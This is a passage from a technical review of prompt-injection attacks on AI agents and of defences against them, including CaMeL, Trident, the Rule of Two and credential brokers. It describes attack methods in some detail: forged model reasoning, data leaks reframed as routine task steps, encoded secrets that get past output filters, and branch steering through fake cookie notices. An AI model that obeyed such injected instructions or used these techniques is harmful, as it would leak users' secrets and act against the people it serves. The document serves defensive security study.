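Repeated attacks are often not independent, meaning that the outcome of one attempt changes the chances of the next. In Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 4.6, a single attack on its graphical interface succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards. If attempts had been independent, 20 would have given a 98 percent chance of at least one success, and failure after 200 would have been almost impossible. But by the 200th attempt, only 78.6 percent of attacks had succeeded without safeguards, and 57.1 percent with them. Some combinations of task and attack probably kept failing, while others succeeded early.

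An average can hide these differences. Suppose the agent at one in every 200 companies always obeys a certain email, and the agents at the other 199 never do. The average success rate is 0.5 percent, but sending the email to the same company 500 times works no better than sending it once. An attacker who sends it to 500 companies chosen at random again has about a 92 percent chance of at least one success.

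For this reason some system cards report two rates. The per-attempt rate is the share of all attempts that succeed, and the per-scenario rate is the share of test environments in which at least one attempt succeeds. With ten environments and ten attempts in each, ten successes give a per-attempt rate of 10 percent. The per-scenario rate is 10 percent if all ten successes occur in one environment, but 100 percent if each environment has one.

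Repeated attempts can also succeed more often than independence would predict, because an attacker who sees which attempts fail can write a better one. Rahman and Kim tested five wordings of the same attack on GPT-4o. The wordings' success rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent and averaged 52 percent, so repeating a single wording might have gained nothing. An attacker who tried three different wordings had about a 96 percent chance that at least one would work, compared with 89 percent for three independent attempts at the average rate.

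A company can also change the odds by blocking the sender after it notices the first strange ticket, and a supplier can do so by patching the flaw. The calculation therefore shows why small percentages can be a concern, but it doesn't forecast what will happen to any particular agent.

### Whether models recognise who is speaking

Low attack success rates don't explain why a model resists. Ye and colleagues distinguish between a model that registers where a text came from and one that has learned to recognise familiar attacks. Rewording an instruction on a web page shouldn't matter if the model registers that the page is only data, but a model that has only learned what attacks look like might follow an instruction written in a new style.

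The classifier experiments by Ye and colleagues, mentioned earlier, suggest that models identify a speaker largely by style. To see whether this affects behaviour, the researchers wrote text that imitated a model's private reasoning and placed it where an outsider could write. In one test, an agent with access to a file of secrets had to summarise a web page. An ordinary injected command to upload the file succeeded 26 percent of the time on gpt-oss-20b and at most 2 percent of the time on every other model. Adding the forged reasoning raised the rate to between 56 and 70 percent on every model.

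The researchers tested whether the forged text worked because of its argument or its style. They used harmful requests typed into a chat, which let them vary the two separately. The quality of the argument hardly mattered, since absurd justifications succeeded 60 percent of the time and plausible ones 63 percent. When they had another model rewrite the forgeries with the same argument but without the characteristic style, success fell from 61 to 10 percent.

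This is strong evidence that style has a causal effect, because the rewrite was meant to change only style. It may have changed other things too, but classifier readings of the target model's internal activations moved in the same direction. The classifier measured how strongly the model represented text as its own reasoning, and the forged text averaged 79 percent, compared with 68 percent for the model's real reasoning. After the rewrite, the forged text's score fell to 29 percent.

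Ye and colleagues also tested the more common case, in which an injected command imitates a user. They relabelled the users' words in 200 real conversations as tool output. Across four open models, the classifiers still scored those words as 76 to 88 percent "user". They also placed one command inside 212 different framings. Framings that simply declared the text to come from the user made up 24 percent of the set but all of the 5 percent with the highest measured confusion.

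The classifiers need access to a model's internals, so the researchers used them only on open models of roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters. The forgery tests also included OpenAI's GPT-5 family and o4-mini, all from 2025. Newer models may well resist this forgery, but that wouldn't show that they track where text comes from, because a developer could simply train a model on thousands of examples until it rejected them.

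Ye and colleagues argue that a model trained to distrust anything resembling its own reasoning may have to distrust its real reasoning as well, and that one trained to treat every upload as an attack will sometimes refuse its user's requests. They conclude that a lasting defence needs models that reliably perceive roles. They have not built such a model, so nobody has yet shown that fixing role perception would stop injections in practice.

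### Leaks presented as routine procedure

An injected instruction can succeed without imitating anyone. Rahman and Kim gave agents a made-up secret, a rule against disclosing it and a web page to summarise. The page contained an instruction that, if followed, would send the secret to an outside server. The tools only recorded what the agent tried to send, so no data left the computer.

Ten kinds of openly worded attack, including direct commands, hidden text and false urgency, failed in all 200 trials against GPT-4o. The researchers then presented the data leak as a technical step needed to complete the task, or made the outside server look like the trusted one. The eight variants in this set, including one plain version for comparison, had an overall success rate of 40 percent, and two of them succeeded every time.

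Reframing sharply raised the success rate on five of the study's six models. The exception was Mistral 7B, which leaked in about a quarter of trials with either wording. All six models were old when the study appeared in August 2026. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, and the other four were small open models from the same period or earlier. The percentages therefore do not describe current models, although the basic weakness may well persist in them at lower rates.

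GPT-4o's confidentiality rule apparently had very little effect on either kind of attack. When Rahman and Kim removed it, the open attacks still failed every time, and the success rate for the reframed ones changed from 31.9 to 38.1 percent, a difference smaller than the variation between identical runs. The new wording therefore probably did not work by getting GPT-4o to disregard the rule. GPT-4o was more likely to follow a request that read like part of its job than one that read like a stranger's demand.

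The attack failed when the page called the secret a credential but succeeded when it used some neutral names. This suggests that GPT-4o's caution depended more on the attacker's word choice than on its developer's instructions.

Better instructions helped, but not reliably. A rule that listed forbidden ways to send the secret and also banned sending it "in any form" reduced the attack's success rate to zero in 120 trials. With the list but without that phrase, the rate was 48.8 percent. A developer tidying the prompt could easily delete the phrase without knowing that the defence depended on it.

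Rahman and Kim wrote 13 new framings for the attack from scratch, expecting some to succeed, but all of them failed in 130 trials. Adapting a page that already worked was much easier. One working example therefore helps an attacker a lot, which is a reason for caution in publishing such examples.

The researchers also tried several of the attacks on the ChatGPT website, where none of 48 valid attempts succeeded. With so few attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 7.4 percent. ChatGPT may use a different model, a filter or stricter instructions, and the test couldn't show which of these, if any, explained the result. Like the fall from 31.5 to 0.5 percent for Opus 4.8, the result suggests that safeguards around a model can make a large difference. A company that connects to a model directly may not get the protections that the model's developer includes in its own products.

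### Detectors and attackers who adapt

Another program might catch attacks that the agent misses. Rahman and Kim had GPT-4o-mini read each page only to decide whether it contained an instruction to disclose or transmit a secret. It flagged all 80 reframed examples and no clean pages. The same model had leaked the secret in 62.5 percent of trials when it was the acting agent, so an attack seems to be easier to detect when the model has no other task.

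But the researchers had told the detector exactly what to look for, so they treat its perfect score as an upper limit. A deployed filter encounters wording its designers didn't anticipate, as when EchoLeak's email got past Microsoft's classifier.

Filters on outgoing text have a related weakness because they can miss encoded secrets. Rahman and Kim built a filter that blocked any message containing the secret, then had the injected text ask for the secret in encoded form. The filter reduced the rate of successful leaks from 56.7 percent to only 50 percent. An improved version, which decoded the text first, stopped every encoding it was written to handle but missed a simple letter substitution outside that set.

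Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, tried to detect credential leaks before the model writes anything, so that detection would not depend on how the output is encoded. Their monitor compares the model's internal activations after it has processed the prompt with activations from harmless requests. A large deviation suggests that the prompt is steering the model towards revealing a credential.

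The monitor had an AUROC of 0.998, which is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. Random guessing would score 0.5. Searching the output for the exact credential scored 0.73, and LlamaGuard, a general safety classifier, scored 0.85. The monitor wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of harmless prompts, compared with 18 percent for LlamaGuard.

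Even a 1.5 percent false alarm rate can be a burden. If the furniture shop received 2,000 tickets a day and one was hostile, the monitor would raise about 30 false alarms alongside the real one. Staff who investigate 30 harmless tickets every day may start to dismiss the alerts.

The results come from laboratory tests of a small open model, in which the researchers knew the location of each credential. A company that rents a closed model usually can't read its activations. The study also leaves out credentials passed in tool calls, although many agents use them that way. Chauhan and Revankar describe the work as a research prototype.

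They also planted fake credentials, known as honeytokens, in the context. Nobody has a legitimate reason to send one, so its appearance in the output signals an attack. If the context contains one real key and nine convincing fakes, an attacker who takes one at random will pick a fake nine times out of ten. Those odds no longer hold if the attacker can tell from the context which key works. A third monitor adds up small leaks over a conversation to catch an attacker who extracts a key one character at a time. It caught attacks that message-by-message checks missed, but the researchers tested it on only 50 artificial conversations.

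Other defences retrain the model. Rahman and Kim tested SecAlign, a published method that trains a model to ignore instructions in a separate field for untrusted data. It blocked all 20 attempts at a standard injection of the kind it was designed to stop, but the reframed attacks succeeded 32.5 percent of the time. SecAlign's training covered text tasks and not agents with tools, which made this a harder test, but a company using it to protect an agent would face the same situation.

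*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) provides the broadest evidence against relying on published defence scores. Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including special prompts, retrained models and filters. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers designed attacks for each defence, using automated search and human testers, and got past most of them more than 90 percent of the time.

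The original scores were low largely because the tests used fixed sets of attacks written before the defences existed. A real attacker can study a defence first and keep revising an attack until it works. This takes effort, so a filter that stops careless attackers is still useful, particularly while most injections on the open web remain crude. But a company that expects determined attackers also needs defences that don't depend on the model's judgement, because a near-zero score against older attacks doesn't predict how a model will handle an attack written specifically for it.

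## System designs that limit what a hijacked agent can do

Some designers assume that an injected instruction will eventually fool the model, so they design the surrounding software to limit the harm a fooled model can do. This applies Bargury's idea of a hard boundary to a whole agent. Such designs usually make the agent less useful in exchange for a security guarantee, and researchers have begun to measure how much usefulness is lost.

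### How CaMeL keeps outside text away from the plan

Google DeepMind published the best-known of these designs, CaMeL, in 2025. It extends the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. In that pattern, a privileged model plans the work and can use tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Its answers go into named variables, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without seeing their contents.

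Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting. CaMeL would proceed as follows:

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools. From these alone, it writes a short program in a restricted version of Python.
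2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it in a variable.
3. The interpreter passes the email to the quarantined model, which must return something in the form of an email address. The interpreter stores this in another variable.
4. The interpreter labels each variable with the source of its data and the people who may read it. The address came from an email, so it inherits the email's untrusted label.
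5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy for that tool. In this example, the policy always permits reading email but permits sending only to an address the user trusts. For any other address, the interpreter can ask the user.

If the email also contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger, the quarantined model may try to follow it but has no tool for forwarding anything. The privileged model wrote the program without seeing the instruction. Outside text therefore cannot add an action to the plan, a property security researchers call control-flow integrity.

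The quarantined model can still return the wrong address. DeepMind's researchers pointed out that in Willison's original pattern, an attacker could substitute their own address for Bob's and receive the message. CaMeL's labels and policies prevent this. The attacker's address is not on the user's trusted list, so the interpreter stops before sending.

The protection therefore depends on whoever writes the policies. In EchoLeak, the data left through an image that the chat window loaded, and a CaMeL system would block that only if someone had written a policy for displaying answers. DeepMind's paper acknowledges that users must specify and maintain these policies. Willison is nervous about any design that requires this, because he finds such rules hard to think through himself.

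### The cost in completed tasks

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial tasks that a lead agent divides among four specialist agents. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers ran CaMeL without policies, so these figures measure only the effect of planning before seeing the data.

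Policies make that drawback worse. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved its task completion in the banking section of AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark that plants injections in office, banking, travel and messaging tasks.

The lowest published score comes from *SecureClaw* (2026), which reran CaMeL's released code on all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks that contained no attack. SecureClaw's own design and another called Progent each completed 59. *SecureClaw* tested CaMeL, a competing design, through an adapter, so a carefully tuned CaMeL system might do better. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task.

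Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined arose because the planner fixed the program too early. An ordinary agent that gets an unexpected result from a tool can make another call, but a CaMeL agent can take only the paths its planner anticipated. In several runs, a specialist agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a similar machine or period. The lead agent's program then used the substitute data without detecting the mismatch.

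*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons exaggerate how much defenses reduce task completion. The comparisons count a task as failed if a policy blocks an action, but let the undefended agent act without approval. Many companies require a person to approve an undefended agent's important actions. When Kolluri and colleagues allowed approvals for both kinds of agent, a defended agent with simple labels completed as many AgentDojo tasks as the undefended one and needed up to a third fewer approvals.

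The agent Prudentia has access to the policies while it plans and can ask the user to vouch for a document. If an email contains a to-do list of ten items, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. This saves effort, but if the list also contains a malicious item that the user overlooks, the approval covers that item too.

CaMeL's drawbacks may still be worth accepting with better models, because its limit on the plan also holds against wording that nobody has tried yet. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, while the older GPT-4.1 failed 36.1 percent of the time. But those attacks were standard ones, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5's result as evidence of general resistance. PromptArmor's stronger attacks often worked against the newer GPT-5.6 Sol.

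### Gaps in CaMeL's guarantee

Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's labels can miss information that a program reveals indirectly. Suppose a program sets a variable called "rich" to true, changes it to false if a customer's balance is low, and sends an email if it is still true. The email reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL updates a variable's label only when the program changes the variable. When the balance is high, the program leaves "rich" unchanged, so the variable keeps its public label and the policy allows the email.

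CaMeL also retries a program after a failure, but the labels don't cover the retry loop. A secret can affect whether a policy blocks an attempt, so repeated attempts could reveal the secret one bit at a time. These flaws are harder to exploit than ordinary injection, because an attacker who can't influence the planner would need a program that happened to have one of them.

Garby and colleagues built a small programming language that tracks labels without these gaps, and proved its guarantees in Lean, a system for checking proofs by computer. Their agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. In both, the agent's plan had explicitly marked untrusted data as acceptable.

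Even with perfect labels, an attacker may be able to influence which branch of a plan runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to write instructions in advance for everything that might appear there. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with four in AgentDojo. The adapted agents kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models on a standard test of computer use.

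Many of the plans included a step for dismissing cookie notices. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's website. They call this branch steering because the attacker affects which branch of the plan the agent follows but adds nothing to the plan. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents a defence that sets in advance which web requests and tool calls are allowed in each branch. It blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attack cases across four benchmarks.

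CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when one agent instructs another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a lead agent fetched job applicants' details through a database agent, then told a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. A database entry contained an instruction to email the details to an outsider. The first two agents treated the entry as data, but the lead agent put the summary into its message to the notification agent. That agent treated the message as a trusted request from its user, so it planned the extra email and sent it.

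The fix splits each message between agents into an instruction, which the receiving planner can read, and a set of variables, which it can't. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool. On the multi-agent benchmark, this reduced the attack success rate from 0.2 percent with ordinary CaMeL to zero. It also lowered task completion on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points.

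*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check before the program runs. Its software maps every path through the program and tests each against rules, such as one requiring the agent to get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives that path as an example and tries again. The check catches some bad plans before the agent acts, but it also rejects some safe ones because it makes cautious assumptions about loops.

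### When outside text has to decide the next step

CaMeL suits requests that the planner can turn into a complete program in advance. *Trident* (2026) gives an example of a request that doesn't fit this design. A manager forwards a caterer's email about a company event, and an employee tells the agent to do what the caterer asks and pay from the team account. The planner can't write the program in advance because the details of the task are only in the email.

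Trident's planner never reads the email either, but it can send questions about the email to a second model as it works. The second model, which has no tools, reads the email and must choose each answer from a fixed list, such as yes or no. A third model writes the security policy from the employee's request and other trusted inputs. Ordinary software checks everything the three models produce.

That software also limits how many bits of information the planner can learn from outside text. A yes-or-no answer counts as one bit, and a choice among eight options counts as three. Other signals that an attacker could cause, such as a failed call, count against a separate limit. If the two limits are β and σ bits, an attacker can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) courses of action, which is 16 when β = 3 and σ = 1. Trident's designers proved this bound and checked the proof in Lean.

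The bound limits the number of outcomes but doesn't make each one harmless, so every call must also satisfy a policy written by an administrator. In the caterer example, the agent can pay only suppliers already on file, and no more than $5,000. The agent could still pay a false invoice from one of those suppliers if the amount were within the limit.

Under attack, Trident completed 54 to 74 percent of 45 tasks designed to rely on outside text, depending on the model. Its average was higher than that of any other defence in the test. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the calls that the software referred to them.

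### Six patterns for agents with narrower jobs

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, think that general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees. They propose restricting agents to narrower work, so that once an agent has read untrusted text, nothing in it can trigger a harmful action. The paper describes six ways to do this:

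| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Cause a wrong choice, if it is in the request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside text | Change the content of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools handles each document and returns a restricted answer | Distort the answer for its own document |
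| Dual LLM | A privileged model plans, and a quarantined one reads | Change the values in variables |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program in advance, as in CaMeL | Change the data the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the lookup but not the wording of the answer |

Map-reduce gives strong protection for tasks that suit it. If an agent has to find this month's invoices, a separate model can examine each file and answer only yes or no. A hostile file could be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it can't affect the other files. Planning in advance is weaker because ordinary tools can be dangerous in combination. An assistant with a fixed plan to search for files and move them could still move confidential ones to a public drive.

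One of the paper's ten case studies is a customer service chatbot for a furniture retailer. Hostile text would probably come from the customer's own message, so planning before reading outside data would not help. The paper suggests comparing each request with a list of approved ones and running only those that match. The chatbot would then refuse reasonable requests that its developers hadn't foreseen.

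The paper supports its patterns by reasoning about case studies rather than by testing attacks, so it doesn't measure how many tasks each pattern would stop an agent from completing. Willison admires both CaMeL and the six patterns but regrets that neither helps end users. A developer has to build them into the product, which an employee who connects a ready-made assistant to several MCP servers usually can't do.

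### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's Agents Rule of Two is easier to apply because it requires no new software. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes things or communicates with the outside.

An agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, such as human approval. The properties resemble the lethal trifecta, but property C also covers actions that alter or delete data without sending it anywhere.

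In Meta's examples, a travel assistant processes untrusted input and has access to private data, so it must ask before it books anything and can visit only web addresses that come from trusted sources. A research assistant processes untrusted input and can communicate externally, so it runs in a browser with no saved logins. A coding agent has access to sensitive systems and can make changes, so software filters what it reads according to who wrote it. An agent can sometimes change which of these abilities it has during a session, for example by browsing the web first and then losing its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

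Evoke Security (2025), a vendor, objects that the rule either limits what an agent can do or shifts the burden to the user. That is true, but most designs in this section have one of those drawbacks. The greater worry is that a company can easily misjudge which properties an agent has. In EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot's answers could send data out, even though Copilot might have seemed to lack C when it was only answering questions.

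Counting properties within a session also misses attacks that carry over through memory. In Unit 42's attack on a travel assistant, hostile text saved to memory in one session caused the assistant to leak data in another. A company applying the rule would have to treat saved memories as untrustworthy input if they might contain outside text.

The diagram published with the rule labels every combination of two properties "Safe", which overstates their safety. A research assistant without access to private data could still post spam or submit false forms. Meta is more careful in the text, where it says the rule supplements least privilege and does not replace it.

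### Separate identities and short-lived tokens

The designs so far restrict which requests a model can make, but a company can also restrict what happens when the model makes a wrong one. OpenAI says that a valid credential doesn't by itself establish which actions an agent may take, and advises security teams to verify whom the agent is acting for.

This is easier when each agent has its own identity. If the furniture shop's support and returns agents have separate accounts, the shop can give them different permissions, tell them apart in the logs and shut one down without affecting the other. In *We Built An Agent That Broke All of Our Security Rules* (The Hacker News, 2026), the security company Token describes an agent it built without a separate identity. The agent worked inside the user's logged-in browser session, so the server couldn't distinguish its clicks from the user's.

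Token could fix this because it owned both the agent and the application. It made the agent identify itself, restricted it to reading dashboards, and required the user's approval before the agent saved anything. Most companies can't change the other applications their agents use. A draft standard called Web Bot Auth would let a website verify which agent sent a request, but not which person the agent works for.

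Delegated tokens can carry that information. When an employee starts a task, the agent's software presents its own identity and proof that the employee has signed in to an authorisation server. The server issues a token that names both the agent and the employee, works for one service, permits a few actions and expires within minutes, so a thief who finds it in a log the next day can't use it. The short lifetime doesn't help if the thief can obtain new tokens, as the Drift thieves could with refresh tokens.

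A credential broker, a separate program that preferably runs on a separate machine, keeps even short-lived tokens away from the agent. The agent sends the broker a request that contains no secret, such as one to look up a single customer. The broker checks which agent sent the request and whether the broker's rules allow it, then adds the token, forwards the request and returns only the result. An attacker who gets the model to reveal everything in its context gets no token, and neither does code running on the agent's machine, as long as that machine has no other credentials.

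The broker doesn't solve the confused deputy problem, because a hijacked agent can still use it to do anything its rules permit. Those rules therefore have to be narrow. The broker is also a valuable target, because it holds or can obtain credentials for every connected service.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) tested such limits by assuming that the attack on the model had already worked. The researchers inserted malicious tool calls directly, so the result depended mainly on the software enforcing the limits. In a separate test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, that software lowered task completion by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve some blocked actions.

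### Outbound traffic, approval and logs

An outbound allowlist lets an agent's software contact only the destinations on the list. The attacks on Copilot and Agentforce exposed several ways to get such a list wrong. The list should contain exact addresses instead of whole domains, leave out services that fetch other addresses on request, and cover DNS lookups. Someone also has to remove domains that the company no longer controls.

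A list of destinations does not account for what the agent sends, so it would not have stopped a reply to Alibaba's server. Kolluri and colleagues use a stricter rule that lets an agent send data only if every recipient is entitled to read it. The rule also covers email, but it requires accurate data labels.

Human reviewers can decide whether to allow actions that no rule can settle, but approval prompts have often failed. They are most useful when they are rare and show the exact action, recipient and data. Even a careful reviewer can miss data hidden in invisible characters, so approval works best alongside the other controls.

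Logs can help a company find out what it lost in an attack, although they don't stop the attack. A useful log records the text the agent read, each tool call, the person who started the task, and any calls the software blocked. Blocked calls matter because a series of them may be the only sign that someone is testing the agent. The agent should not have permission to alter the log. The log will contain customers' messages, so the company has to restrict who can read it and decide how long to keep it.

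### The furniture shop's agent, redesigned

The shop's original agent read tickets in the same context in which it chose its tool calls, and it used an administrator's key. Suppose the shop has 40,000 customers and rebuilds the agent as follows:

1. When a ticket arrives, ordinary software finds the matching customer account from the login, or from the email address on the form. It ignores any account details in the message itself.
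2. A model without tools reads the ticket and chooses one of eight categories, such as "damaged item" or "late delivery". One category is "other", which goes to an employee, as does any ticket with no matching account.
3. Ordinary software carries out the fixed steps for that category. For a damaged item, it looks up the customer's orders and asks for a draft reply.
4. For the lookup, a broker uses a token that can read only that customer's name and orders. The token expires after five minutes.
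5. Another model without tools writes the reply from the ticket and the orders. Software then removes any links, images and invisible characters.
6. The sending tool accepts the text of the reply but no recipient. It always uses the email address on the customer's account.

The design combines an action selector with quarantined models. The software can send one replacement part per order if the part is worth less than a fixed amount, and an employee decides on anything more expensive. The agent saves no memories, has its own identity, and can contact only the broker and the model provider.

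| | Original agent | Redesigned agent |
|---|---|---|
| Records reachable from one ticket | All 40,000 customers and the billing system | One customer's name and orders |
| Possible recipients | Any address the model supplies | The address on that customer's account |
| Credential lifetime | No expiry | Five minutes |
| Links and images in replies | Allowed | Removed |

In the original attack, a stranger submitted a ticket with a hidden request for five other customers' addresses. If the stranger has an account, the new agent would probably classify the ticket as a late delivery and look up the stranger's own orders. The request might still influence the model that writes the reply, but that model has no other customer's data and no tool to get it.

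Token theft would also do less damage. If the shop receives 2,000 tickets a day at a steady rate and uses one five-minute token for each, about seven tokens are valid at any moment. A thief who copied all seven could read seven customers' orders for a few minutes, whereas the old administrator key would let them read everything until the shop cancelled it.

This design is less flexible. A customer who wants an invoice sent to an accountant has to wait for an employee, because the agent can't write to a new address. A ticket about two unrelated problems may end up in the wrong category. The new system hardly counts as an agent, since no model chooses the tool calls. The shop could use something like Trident for the tickets in the "other" category, but that would give outside text more influence.

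### What an attacker could still do

An attacker could still corrupt the reply to one customer. Anyone who knows a customer's email address can enter it on the public form and write a ticket that makes the model include a false warning, such as a request to call a number and confirm a card. The shop would then send that warning to the customer from its real address. Removing links doesn't remove phone numbers, and a filter for phone numbers would miss some of the ways they can be written.

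The shop could prevent this by requiring customers to log in, or by having the model write replies from the category and the order without seeing the ticket. Requiring a login would inconvenience people who bought as guests, and without the ticket, the model couldn't answer a question about which leg had cracked.

A dishonest customer could get a free part by claiming that an undamaged table arrived broken. People can tell a human employee the same lie, but an agent makes it easier to repeat across many accounts, so the shop would need a daily limit on free parts. An attacker could also fill the employees' queue with thousands of odd tickets, perhaps to hide a more serious one.

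Someone who takes over a customer's email account could read the replies sent there, including details of past orders. The redesign limits that loss to one customer. It gives much less protection against an attacker who breaks into the broker, because the broker can create a token for any customer in the database.

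## Whether the architecture must be settled before the first agent ships

The furniture shop could redesign its support agent before launch or wait until something goes wrong. According to Faye's *AWS re:Invent takeaways* (2026), John Furrier of theCUBE, a technology video network, said in December 2026 that enterprises adopting agents need provable security first. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), CISA and four other agencies, lists 18 security prerequisites to consider before introducing agents.

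The case for settling the architecture first has three premises:

1. Companies can't yet rely on a model to reject injected instructions.
2. Once an attack succeeds, the damage depends on the agent's permissions and outbound channels.
3. The first deployment fixes those permissions and channels, later agents copy them, and changing them afterwards is slow and costly.

There is good evidence that models do not reliably resist attacks. PromptArmor's attacks succeeded against every current model it tested, at rates from 2.4 to 91.4 percent. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised companies in August 2026 not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model or agent framework, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

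The link between permissions and damage is also well supported. Thieves with the same kind of Drift token got into many companies' records but not Okta's, because Okta had restricted where requests could come from. The link is weaker for harm other than theft, since a hidden instruction in a CV can corrupt a hiring decision even if the screening agent has almost no permissions.

These two premises are reasons to limit any agent before it handles text from strangers alongside real records, but they apply as much to the tenth agent as to the first. A company could accept both and still secure each agent separately, just before its launch. The case for a company-wide design at the start therefore depends on whether early choices persist and spread, and the evidence for that is mostly indirect.

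### Whether early choices persist and spread

Credentials often remain active after they are no longer needed. Most of the leaked credentials in GitGuardian's four-year retest still worked, and companies rarely remove single-use Salesforce apps. Neither finding is about agent pilots. GitGuardian also tested only leaked credentials, so more careful companies presumably do better.

Outbound routes can last too. Microsoft permitted Bing addresses for Bing Chat in 2023, and SearchLeak sent data out through Bing three years later. Microsoft may have copied this permission from one product to the next or added it separately each time.

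AgentCore's default role is the clearest example of a choice that spread, because every developer who accepted it repeated AWS's decision. A company that builds its agents from an internal template could have the same problem on a smaller scale.

In the first scenario described by ASD's ACSC and its partners, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the agent's permissions only at launch. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the agent can then change contracts and approve payments.

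The agencies' second scenario involves an agent that sorts support tickets, much like the furniture shop's. The company adds an outside scheduling component without reviewing it thoroughly and grants broad access at start-up. Because the agent keeps relying on that first permission check, an attacker who compromises the component can use sensitive account functions and then reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. Both scenarios are plausible, but the agencies offer them as illustrations, so they aren't evidence of how often this happens.

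The claim that later changes are slow and costly has the weakest support. Repair times give a rough idea of the delay. Microsoft fixed ShareLeak 41 days after confirming it, while the EchoLeak repair lasted from January to May 2025. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens in one day, although that also cut customers' connections. These figures don't measure financial cost, and they come from suppliers that could make each repair centrally. They are therefore weak evidence of how long changes would take at a company with a dozen agents of its own.

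Microsoft's and Salesforce's fixes for injection attacks kept the basic design, as one would expect if redesigning a product already in use were expensive. But the vendors may have kept it because they thought customers would miss the features a redesign would remove, a reason that would have applied equally before launch.

Replacing a shared key is likely to take more work as more agents use it. Suppose the shop's first agent uses the administrator's key to reach five services. To replace the key, someone has to work out what the agent needs from each service. If six agents later share the key, someone has to check up to 30 combinations of agent and service before safely cancelling it, and the people who built some of the agents may have left. If each agent had its own credentials from the start, the shop could change one agent at a time.

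Other changes remain fairly easy to make after launch. A Drift customer could have added Okta's address restriction at any time before the theft, although the work was manual. The evidence therefore supports identifying the few choices that are hard to undo and making those before launch, rather than settling everything first.

### Which decisions come first

Five decisions belong in that group:

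| Decision | What the shop settles before launch | Why waiting is costly |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A separate account for each agent | Permissions and logs in other systems come to depend on it |
| Token issue | How an agent gets short-lived credentials | Every connection has to use the same method |
| Data reach | Which records one task can open | Staff and other agents come to rely on wider access |
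| Outbound routes | Whom the agent can write to and which addresses its software can contact | Nobody can recall data that has left |
| Logging | A record of what the agent read and did, and for whom | Nobody can recreate a record that was never kept |

Logging is in the table for a different reason from the other entries. A company can usually turn it on in an afternoon, even years after its first agent ships, but the logs won't cover anything that happened earlier. After Alibaba Cloud sent instructions to agents, only companies that already kept transcripts could check whether their agents had received any.

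Filters, system prompts and the choice of model can wait, because the shop can change them without rebuilding its other systems. They still matter a great deal. In PromptArmor's tests, the choice of model alone determined whether a few attacks succeeded or almost all of them did. But the shop will have to revise these choices as attackers adapt and developers release new models. It should repeat its injection tests after each revision, since Rahman and Kim found that removing one phrase from a prompt could undo a defence.

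Human approval falls between the two groups. The first design should include a point at which the software can stop an action and wait for an answer. Once that exists, the shop can easily change which actions need approval as it gains experience.

### What official guidance asks for before launch

The joint guidance lists 18 prerequisites, including least privilege, a sandboxed environment, threat modelling (working out how someone could attack the system) and a tested plan for incidents. Credentials should expire when the job is complete. The list covers most of the decisions in the table but has no item specifically about outbound traffic.

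The NCSC, which co-wrote the guidance, summarised it in a blog post that New Business reprinted. Before a company connects an agent to real systems or data, the NCSC wants the company to decide who owns the agent, who approves its access, who monitors it and who can stop it. The NCSC considers an agent not ready for deployment if the company can't understand, monitor or contain its actions.

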